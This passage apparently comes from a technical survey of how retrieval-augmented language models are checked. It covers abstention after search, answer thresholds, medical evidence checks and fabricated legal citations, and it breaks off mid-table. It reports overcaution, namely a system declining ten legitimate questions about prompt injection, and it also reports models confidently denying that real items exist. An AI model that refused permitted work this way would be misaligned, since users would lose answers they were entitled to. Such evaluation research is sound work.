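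A second search of the small collections had almost nothing left to find, so the fairer test searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, archived web pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, small collections | 81.0 | 74.2 | 65.0 | About 1 |
| One search, full collections | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | About 1 |
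| Gate, full collections | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger, full collections | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | About 4.6 |
| Tool agent, full collections | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

Accuracy with one search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no method of further searching recovered the loss. The differences between methods are also close to the noise. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search with almost identical inputs, accuracy changed by two to five points. In a later run under steadier conditions, the gate gained one to four points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points below a single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 better. These search experiments used one small model, and a stronger one might plan its searches better.

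On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. Missing evidence doesn't explain this, because the system did about as well as before on claims that the evidence could settle. The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims. The full collection contained related pages, and the judge now ruled for or against claims it had previously left undecided. Nobody checked whether those pages justified some of the new verdicts, so wrong labels could account for part of the drop.

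AVeriTeC is different, because many of the web pages the annotators cited were missing from the archive or didn't turn up in the search. Accuracy fell by 33 points even on the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, and the search returned all the cited pages for only six of those claims.

Two other studies found more directly that searching can make models answer when they shouldn't. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones asked about the future, had a false premise, or were too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, its accuracy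 levelled off at about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse up to the limit of 19.

The likely reason is that documents seldom state what nobody knows. Six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when the retrieved documents appeared to support an answer to an unanswerable question and none indicated a problem with the question. They abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but only 13% to 22% of the search results were documents of this kind.

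*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 300 of these, the correct response was to abstain, because they concerned features that the game's wiki described only after the searchable copy was made. One search raised correct abstention on these questions from 17.1% to 56.4%, since the retrieved pages visibly lacked the answer. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on the 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. That is about 30 fewer correct abstentions and roughly six more correct answers. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, then searched further and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The study's design doesn't separate the effect of the new queries from that of the extra text.

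Thakur and colleagues also distinguish an honest refusal from a denial. One model, asked how many points of protection copper horse armor gives, replied that the item didn't exist and so gave 0. The item does exist, but it was added to the wiki after the cut-off. This is the same mistake as reading "no allergic reactions" into a record that doesn't mention any.

After a second search, the system should drop its initial refusal only if a new passage supplies the missing item. It should also stop searching if it repeats an action. In the small Wikipedia collections, 99 of the tool agent's 193 investigations ended for this reason. One or two extra rounds of searching is a sensible starting limit.

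Adding examples of correct abstention to the prompt can also help. When Xie and colleagues did this with six models, average abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

### Combining checks, and what they cost

*Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) tested whether three techniques work better together than alone: a web search for questions that the local collection covered poorly, a second verifier model, and confidence thresholds that varied with the question's difficulty. Krishnan reports that none helped alone, but all three together cut abstentions from 40% to 2%.

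The test used only 50 queries: 15 ordinary questions, 10 legitimate ones about subjects such as prompt injection, and 25 attacks. The published results for single additions cover the 25 queries that weren't attacks, while those for the full combination cover all 50, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The labels are a bigger problem. The original system declined the ten questions about prompt injection and similar subjects. With the second verifier added, it gave the same replies, but the verifier labelled them "unsupported" instead of "abstained". Recorded abstentions therefore fell from 40% to 0%, and the recorded hallucination rate rose from 0% to 40%. Krishnan calls this hallucination rate a labelling artefact. The full combination also has a recorded hallucination rate of 40%, so its fall in abstentions may be largely the same artefact. Krishnan adds that it refused 34%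 of the attacks, although its recorded abstention rate of 2% of 50 amounts to only one abstention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the checks reinforce each other. It is a good reason to record what the system did separately from the verdict that led to it.

Adding the second verifier raised the average time per query from 5.2 seconds to 7.5, and the full system took 23.4 seconds. Krishnan attributes the longest delay to extra modules for measuring hallucinations, which a live system could leave out.

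How much a loop costs depends on how often the system uses it. CiteGuard-RAG writes at most two drafts. It retried 0.9% of the housing questions and 30% of those in PrivacyQA, so a builder who budgeted from the housing test would underestimate the cost of other documents. Xie and colleagues measure cost per useful result:

tokens per correct response = total cost / number of correct answers and correct abstentions,

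where the cost of a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus 0.25 for each token it reads and 500 for each search. Search doubled the average across their nine models, from 382 to 765. For most models, the most expensive outcome was answering a question that had no answer, because they kept searching for one. The examples of correct abstention reduced the cost from 733 to 584 across the six models tested with them, so here better abstention also saved money.

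### Choosing how often to answer

A system that refuses more often usually makes fewer errors, but it also withholds correct answers. Two measures describe this trade:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

error among answered questions = wrong answers / questions answered.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on the answered questions alone does not penalize refusals. A system that answers one easy question out of 1,000 can score 100%.

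*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, which separately estimates the chance that a model's answer from memory is correct and the chance that its answer from the retrieved passages is correct. SABER abstains if neither estimate reaches a threshold τ. The table converts the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Threshold τ | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Error among answered |
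|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 840 | 612 | 228 | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 651 | 545 | 106 | 16.3% |
| 0.95 | 412 | 380 | 32 | 7.8% |

Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.50 removes 122 wrong answers and 67 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.95 removes another 74 wrong answers but costs 165 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm an error does. If one wrong answer does as much harm as *k* correct answers do good, the value of a setting is

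correct answers − *k* × wrong answers.

The strictest setting is then better than the middle one if 74*k* is greater than 165, which means *k* above about 2.2. For a single question, the system should answer if the probability *p* that its answer is correct satisfies

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If an error is nine times as harmful as a correct answer is useful, *p*, the estimated probability that the answer is correct, has to exceed 90% before the system answers. This threshold works only if labelled examples confirm the probability estimates. SABER may release an answer from the model's memory instead of retrieved evidence, which wouldn't suit a clinician who needs a source.

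Lowering the threshold for releasing an answer eventually adds only unsupported answers. Qiu and colleagues tested an evaluator on artificial evidence gaps. When it released answers to 30% of questions, 16% of those answers lacked support. This share rose to 36% at 50% coverage and 55% at 70%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 251, 320 and 318 supported answers, so going from 50% to 70% coverage released 200 more answers but no additional supported ones.

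A threshold can also be so strict that the system is useless. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter with a threshold of 0.85 released two answers to 2,000 trivia questions, both correct. On 500 questions from another dataset, it released one answer, which was wrong. The error rates among answered questions were therefore 0% and 100%, but both are based on too few answers to mean much.

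The choice of score matters as much as the threshold set on it. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) describes a critic that rates how safe the evidence is to rely on. On biased evidence, withholding the 20% of answers whose evidence it rated lowest raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%. Per 1,000 questions, that removes about 170 wrong answers and 30 correct ones. With a standard cross-encoder's relevance scores, refusing more often barely improved accuracy on the same evidence.

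Checks that also improve the answers can do better than any threshold, which can only withhold answers and so can't increase the number of correct ones. In one test of *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, a bare model answered 84.4% of questions and was wrong on 51.8% of those. With the system's checks, it answered 62.8% and was wrong on 10.4% of those. Correct answers per 1,000 questions rose from about 407 to 563.

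A builder has to set the threshold using questions from the system's own field. When Zhu and colleagues left one dataset, ConflictBank, out of SABER's training, SABER's accuracy on that dataset fell from 79.7% to 54.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, even without abstention. On most of the other datasets, the loss was about three points or less. A confidence estimate that is reliable on trivia may be far too high on questions about drug labels, and the system would then release answers the threshold was meant to stop.

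## How reliable the checks are in healthcare

Evidence for medical questions is hard to find because an answer often needs several facts, such as the findings that separate one diagnosis from another, and the passages that contain them may not resemble the question. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had people with medical training examine each stage, from the search to the finished answer.

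### Missing evidence and unused evidence

The test used 100 real patient questions and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Clinicians marked the facts for the patient questions. GPT-4o picked the facts for the exam questions from expert explanations, and a medical student agreed with 80.9% of a sample of its choices.

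GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question from memory and again with the top 16 passages from a collection of research papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia articles. Eighteen annotators then made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared the passages with the required facts, and nine residents or clinical fellows checked the answers.

A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one required fact, so a passage on the right disease could still fail.

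| Result for the top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Required facts that the passages supported | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

A perfect filter on these passages would still leave about 59% of the required facts without support, because the search never found them.

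The models also made poor use of what the search did find. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. No retrieved passage matched 11.1% of GPT-4o's references or 34.5% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues looked up a subset of these unmatched references and couldn't confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

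With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, or 12 fewer answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%, a difference of two answers that could easily be chance. Annotators also agreed less about factuality than about anything else they judged.

Retrieval also made some answers less complete. It raised Llama's coverage of required facts from 51.9% to 57.1% when the search found the fact and Llama cited the passage, but lowered coverage from 46.7% to 39.4% when the search missed the fact. Llama apparently left out facts it would otherwise have included from memory. A grounding check would miss such an omission, even if the missing fact were a contraindication.

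Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often factual. For Llama, 94.0% of statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% and 95.2%. One GPT-4o answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. A rule that only compared numbers would have passed the claim. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer included material from them.

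### A better query and a trained filter

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies together. To improve the search, the model answers the question from memory, and the system uses that answer, including its reasoning, as the query. To remove irrelevant results, a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads the top 256 passages and accepts or rejects each one. The generator receives at most 32 of the accepted passages. If the filter rejects them all, the generator answers without retrieved passages.

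The filter was trained on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages labelled by the medical students. Its F1 score on held-out questions was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for Llama without this training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. Since 21.8% of the passages were relevant, accepting all of them would score about 0.36. Expert labels therefore helped a small model beat a much larger one, but the filter still made many mistakes.

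The main test used 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks that were not used to train the filter. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | New query and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
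| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

All nine models did better with the remedies than with conventional RAG, but the two strongest did no better with them than without retrieval. The pattern was similar on 1,278 clinical cases from the JAMA medical journals. There, conventional RAG lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the remedies raised it to 84.4%.

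Today's leading models are stronger than GPT-5.4, so they would probably gain little on questions like these. But the benchmarks mostly test established knowledge. Kim and colleagues point out that the benchmarks rarely cover recent guideline changes, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter and the new query separately on the two Llama models, using the same five benchmarks.

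| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional RAG | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Filter only | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| New query only | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Both | 60.5 | 68.6 |

For the smaller model, the filter added 1.8 points with or without the new query. For the larger one, it added 0.3 points without the new query and 0.2 with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that both the filter and the new query contributed, but nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the new query. On MMLU-Pro, one of the five benchmarks, adding the filter to the new query lowered the larger model's accuracy from 79.7% to 75.4%. A builder with a strong generator should therefore test the filter separately before running it on 256 passages per question.

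Annotators examined 27 of the JAMA cases, answered by Llama-3.1-8B, to see whether the evidence itself had improved. The share of cited passages that were irrelevant fell from 51.0% with conventional RAG to 36.3% with the remedies. The top eight passages supported 41.1% of the required facts, up from 33.6%. But the number of cases with no relevant passage among the top eight was five with conventional RAG and six with the remedies.

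One reason is that the new query depends on the model's first guess. In a case about a child with ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, the first guess was parvovirus B19, so the system searched for evidence on parvovirus and found none for ehrlichiosis. A grounding check could pass a draft based on that search, since the passages may accurately describe the wrong disease.

Kim and colleagues also used 2,019 dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models read each patient's notes, without the section that gave the diagnosis, and listed the most likely diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often with the remedies than without retrieval. Conventional RAG alone produced a gain of 8.2 points.

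For 40 of these patients, two dermatology residents rated the smaller Llama's lists without knowing which system had produced them, and a senior dermatologist settled disagreements. The top three diagnoses included an appropriate one in 85.0% of cases with the remedies and 75.0% with conventional RAG. With so few cases, the remedies' true effect could be anywhere from 2.5 points worse to 25 points better. The lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis for six patients with the remedies, and for the same number with conventional RAG and without retrieval.

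### Checking judgements against trial reports

An evaluator can also find that a correct judgement lacks support in its source. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) tested this on assessments of clinical trials. Before relying on a trial, reviewers judge its risk of bias, the chance that its methods distorted the result. They ask, for example, whether patients were randomly assigned to treatments and whether many dropped out.

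The study used 97 trial reports from a single review by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered mental health programmes in low- and middle-income countries, and its human reviewers had already assessed every trial. The test had three steps:

1. GPT-5, o3-mini or GPT-3.5 answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained its answers.
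2. For each answer, software ran a keyword search of the trial report, using the question, the answer and the explanation as the query. It kept the five best passages, each 1,400 characters long.
3. GPT-5 acted as the evaluator. It labelled the answer as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the text behind its verdict.

The models often agreed with the human reviewers. When Liang and colleagues merged the possible ratings into two groups, GPT-5's overall risk-of-bias ratings always matched the reviewers'. But the evaluator found support for only about 63% of those ratings. Average support across all questions was roughly 60% to 65% for each of the three models.

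Agreement also varied with the type of bias. The study's abstract reports a two-group accuracy of 90% to 98%, but the detailed results show only 78% to 83% for missing data and outcome measurement. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.81 for GPT-5's overall ratings but only 0.29 for its answers on outcome measurement.

The agreement figures show how well the models assessed trials, but not how well GPT-5 worked as an evaluator, because Liang and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. GPT-5 also judged some of its own answers, so it may have repeated its mistakes.

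The measured share of unsupported answers is probably higher than the true share. The evaluator found support for more answers when it received three passages instead of one, and for still more with five, so the search may have missed passages in the report that support some of the remaining answers. The models could also answer "no information", which may be correct even though no passage states it. An auditor should therefore treat "unsupported" verdicts as answers to check rather than as a count of errors.

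The names of the error rates can also mislead, because "strict" is defined in two ways. Liang and colleagues' "conservative" rate counts answers that are contradicted or not found, and their "strict" rate adds those that are out of scope. GPT-5's conservative rate was 34.8% and its strict rate was 35.7%. In the claim-level scores described earlier, the strict rate counts only contradictions.

The results depended heavily on the evaluator. GPT-3.5, given the same material, labelled many more answers as out of scope instead of deciding whether the report supported them. Embedding similarity was almost useless as a check, because the median similarity between an explanation and its closest passage was 0.49 for supported answers and 0.46 for the rest.

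The quality of the original answers mattered too. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the trials with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and two-group accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%. The keyword search scores barely changed, so worse retrieval doesn't explain the drop.

The full process took 50 to 158 seconds per trial. Liang and colleagues suggest accepting supported answers with less oversight and sending the others to someone trained in assessing evidence. At the rates they found, that person would still review more than a third of the answers. They advise against running the system without expert oversight.

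### Four tests for a quotation

The evidence can also be the patient's own words. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of depression from interviews or social media posts. For each piece of text, it retrieves the five closest definitions from a list of symptoms. GPT-4.1 then records whether the text supports or contradicts each symptom and how intense the symptom is, and quotes up to 25 words from the text.

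The system accepts a piece of evidence only if it passes four tests:

1. The symptom is one of those retrieved for that piece of text.
2. The entry uses the permitted values: support, neutral or contradict, with an intensity of 0, 1 or 2.
3. The quotation can be found in the original text.
4. If the entry reports that a symptom is present or absent, the quotation supports that reading.

For example, "I cannot sleep most nights" could support an entry for disturbed sleep, but the definition of disturbed sleep could not, because it isn't evidence that this person has the symptom. Before estimating the person's risk, the system discards any entry that fails even one test.

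Exact rules can handle the first three tests, but the fourth requires interpretation. A short quotation can also lose its context. If the person's next sentence was "The baby wakes up every two hours", the quotation would still be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence of depression. The evaluator should therefore also receive the surrounding sentences.

Saidi and Almulla tested the system on 189 interviews, including 57 with people whose questionnaire scores indicated depression. Its F1 score, averaged over the groups with and without depression, was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for MentalRoBERTa, a language model adapted to mental health text. The system detected 82% of the 57 people with depression, missing about ten. Saidi and Almulla also tested it on the posts of 909 Reddit users.

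These results don't show how well the four acceptance tests work. The main ablations, which test the system with one part missing, removed the symptom retrieval, the calibration or the joint prediction of risk and severity, but not the acceptance tests. In another comparison, retrieval is reported to raise F1 from 0.81 to 0.84, but the caption calls the results "expected", so they may not be measurements. Evaluating the acceptance tests directly would require clinicians to label a sample of accepted and rejected entries.

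### Using guidelines to check a diagnosis

An evaluator can check whether each step toward a diagnosis followed clinical guidelines. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, which does this for an agent that requests examinations, reads the results and names a disease.

GLEAN first retrieves guidelines for the disease the agent named. A language model then answers yes or no to whether each step fits a guideline. The rating for step *t* is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the total for both answers:

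*s*ₜ = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

GLEAN converts each rating to log odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight. With one guideline and *T* steps, the total is

*S* = Σ β^(*T* − *t*) × log(*s*ₜ / (1 − *s*ₜ)).

Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the last step counts in full, the one before it counts half, and so on. A rating of 0.5 adds nothing, and a lower rating counts against the diagnosis. Finally, GLEAN turns the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct:

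*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*wS* + *b*))).

It learns *w* and *b* from 100 runs with known outcomes, and averages *p* over many plausible values of both. Suppose the patient's history is rated 0.9, the physical examination 0.4 and the scan 0.8. These ratings contribute 0.55, −0.20 and 1.39, which add up to about 1.73. If *w* were 1 and *b* were 0, the probability would be 85%.

When GLEAN has several guidelines, it uses both the average and the lowest rating for each step. If the result is too uncertain, it retrieves another guideline for the diagnosis and two for competing diseases. It then lowers the rating of any step that also fits a competing disease. Abdominal tenderness, for instance, may fit several diseases.

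Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital cases from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of patient records. The patients had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). For each of two agents, the researchers selected 2,000 runs so that half ended in the correct diagnosis. The table gives AUROC for the larger agent, Qwen3-30B. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

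| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without guidelines | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no rating with one guideline | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GLEAN with three guidelines | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GLEAN with extra checks when uncertain | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Much of the improvement came from the content of the guidelines. With the smaller agent, Qwen2.5-7B, and one guideline per case, AUROC rose from 0.63 with a blank guideline to 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text.

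Calibration barely changed how GLEAN ranked the runs, but in the same setting it cut the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct diagnoses from 22.3 percentage points to 3.6. A hospital needs accurate probabilities to set a rule such as sending every case below 90% to a doctor. But the test set was built so that half the runs were correct, so a hospital whose agent is right more or less often would have to recalibrate GLEAN on its own cases.

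Results also varied between diseases. In the half of Qwen3-30B's runs that GLEAN rated most likely to be correct, the diagnosis was wrong in 3.7% of diverticulitis runs, 4.8% of cholecystitis runs and 28.3% of pancreatitis runs. If fewer of the pancreatitis runs were correct overall, that would explain part of the difference. Either way, using a single threshold for all three diseases would be risky.

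GLEAN can also choose among several attempts at the same case. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3% when GLEAN picked the best of 16 runs. Choosing the most common diagnosis instead gave 70.0%.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs alongside GLEAN's scores and rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. One said the scores helped show where to look. The study measured their opinions and how well they agreed on where the agent first went wrong. It did not test whether they caught more errors with GLEAN than without it.

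Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a guideline may be flawed or outdated, so a hospital also has to record when each one stops applying.

### How researchers test medical systems

Few researchers check whether medical answers follow from the retrieved evidence. The scoping review *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers 157 studies of such models in healthcare, all of which appeared between January 2024 and May 2026.

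| What the study did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had people evaluate the system | 94 | 59.9% |
| Measured the quality of the retrieved evidence | 47 | 29.9% |
| Formally assessed safety | 45 | 28.7% |
| Measured grounding | 41 | 26.1% |
| Checked individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 | 14.0% |
| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| Tested how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |
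| Ran a prospective clinical study | 2 | 1.3% |

Clinicians or other experts often took part in the human evaluations, but only 26 of the 94 studies reported how well the evaluators agreed with one another. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two systems reflects their quality or the evaluators' differing standards. Automatic judges call for the same caution, since only 15 of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge reported any measure to control its bias.

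Most of the systems were never used in a clinic. Zhao and colleagues classed 140 of the studies as offline only, and just three monitored a system in real use. Only 21 systems searched material from patient records.

A prospective study follows a system as clinicians use it, so it can show whether a check changes what they do. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial of language models in diagnosis as evidence that better outputs don't necessarily lead doctors to make better decisions. They recommend comparing any medical RAG system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method, collection or intended use changes.

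### What a clinician needs to see

The FDA issued guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, a clinician who uses such software should be able to review the reasons behind some of its recommendations, and should not have to depend mainly on what it advises.

A list of references is a poor basis for such a review. In Kim and colleagues' first test, more than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were irrelevant, so a clinician who followed a citation would often have found no support for the advice. For the metformin question, a useful display would show the deciding sentence from P4 and the label's date next to the answer. If the system had rejected P1, it could also show that passage and the reason. The clinician could then check the advice in a few seconds and notice if the evaluator had chosen the wrong label.

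## How reliable the checks are in law and compliance

A legal source can be genuine, current and on topic but still not support an answer, because its rule applies to a different kind of case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. They have 60, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows that long when a federal agency is a party. An incorrect "yes" could cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. A user who got that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

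### What counts as support

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should test legal claims for warrant. They define it as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* such as a statute or judgment, and a legal context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim only if it meets five conditions:

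- It exists, and so do the quotation and the page that the answer cites.
- It supports the claim. A judgment may discuss a subject at length without deciding the point in question.
- It applies in this jurisdiction and court, and at this stage of the case.
- It is still in force on the relevant date. A later court may have overruled it, or a legislature may have amended it.
- It has the status that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion doesn't bind anyone, and a blog post can't stand in for a statute.

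The evaluator needs to check only claims that could change what the user does. For each one, an annotator picks one of seven labels instead of just "supported" or "unsupported". For example, in an answer about an appeal, a 30-day rule that covers a narrower claim than the answer makes is labeled "partial support". A California trial order cited in a British Columbia housing dispute is labeled "out of scope". "Unsettled" means that valid authorities disagree or that none decides the matter.

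Taranukhin and Shwartz score the system's response separately. The system may answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise, abstain, or combine these. A response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero. The system also loses credit for refusing everything if it could have given a narrower answer.

In a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 sample answers to six questions by hand and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. Many answers passed the checks for existence and relevance but failed on warrant. The questions were designed to produce this result, so the pilot shows that the labels can be told apart, but not how often real systems fail.

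They also reply to five objections:

- **Existing legal benchmarks already test citations.** Those benchmarks check whether a source exists, is relevant and matches a sentence. They don't record the date, court and legal status for every claim.
- **Retrieval solves the problem.** Retrieval supplies legal text, but the answer may overstate it or depend on a rule that the search missed.
- **Lawyers disagree too much for consistent labels.** Annotators can record the disagreement, and a system should get credit for reporting it.
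- **The method costs too much.** Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours of expert time for 250 questions, and suggest starting with a narrow subject such as appeal deadlines.
- **The pilot is small and partly artificial.** They accept this and propose testing real systems next. They add that their case would weaken if warrant rarely changed the verdict.

The appeal example is enough to answer the first two objections. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, especially for a live system. A benchmark only has to be labeled once, but with a live collection someone has to keep recording which rules have changed and which courts they bind.

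### The duty to check citations

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers under this rule for filing cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the rule requires lawyers to at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist. An automated check can help, but the person who signs remains responsible.

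The threat of sanctions has not stopped people from filing invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings that contain them, and the number is still growing. Some lawyers told courts that they hadn't had time to check. When filers don't check their citations, their opponents, law clerks and judges have to. People without a lawyer have the same duty to check but often have no access to a commercial legal database.

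Newer models still produce false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with GPT-3.5, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures count only cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the citation. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which leaves more to check.

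### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can catch such errors. A US case citation has several parts that can be wrong. In "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", the judgment starts on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a reporter (a published series of judgments). The pincite, 767, is the page that supports the point. The brackets give the court and the year.

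The benchmark has 1,300 entries. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 entries are statements by language models about what a case decided. The researchers checked all 300 in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 correct. The full benchmark has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them contain an error.

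Liu and colleagues tested the systems on 390 of the excerpts. Five models worked as agents that could search the web and look up and read cases in CourtListener, a free database of US judgments. Each agent listed every citation, quotation and legal point, marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending, and had at most 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, with Opus 4.8 and a limit of 30 turns.

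Recall here is the share of errors the system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. All figures are percentages.

| System | Recall with tools | Precision with tools | F1 with tools | Recall without tools | Precision without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 40.8 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 36.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 68.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
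| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 31.5 | 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 14.6 |

All five models found more errors with tools, but three also became less precise. For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. A law firm that checks every flag by hand before filing might prefer GPT-5, while a court clerk with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code.

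About one in four citations in the benchmark is wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong in ordinary filings, and the systems performed as they did on the benchmark, only about 10% of GPT-5's flags and 34% of Claude Code's would be correct.

The next table gives recall by type of error, again in per cent.

| Error | How Liu and colleagues created it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
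|---|---|---|---|---|---|
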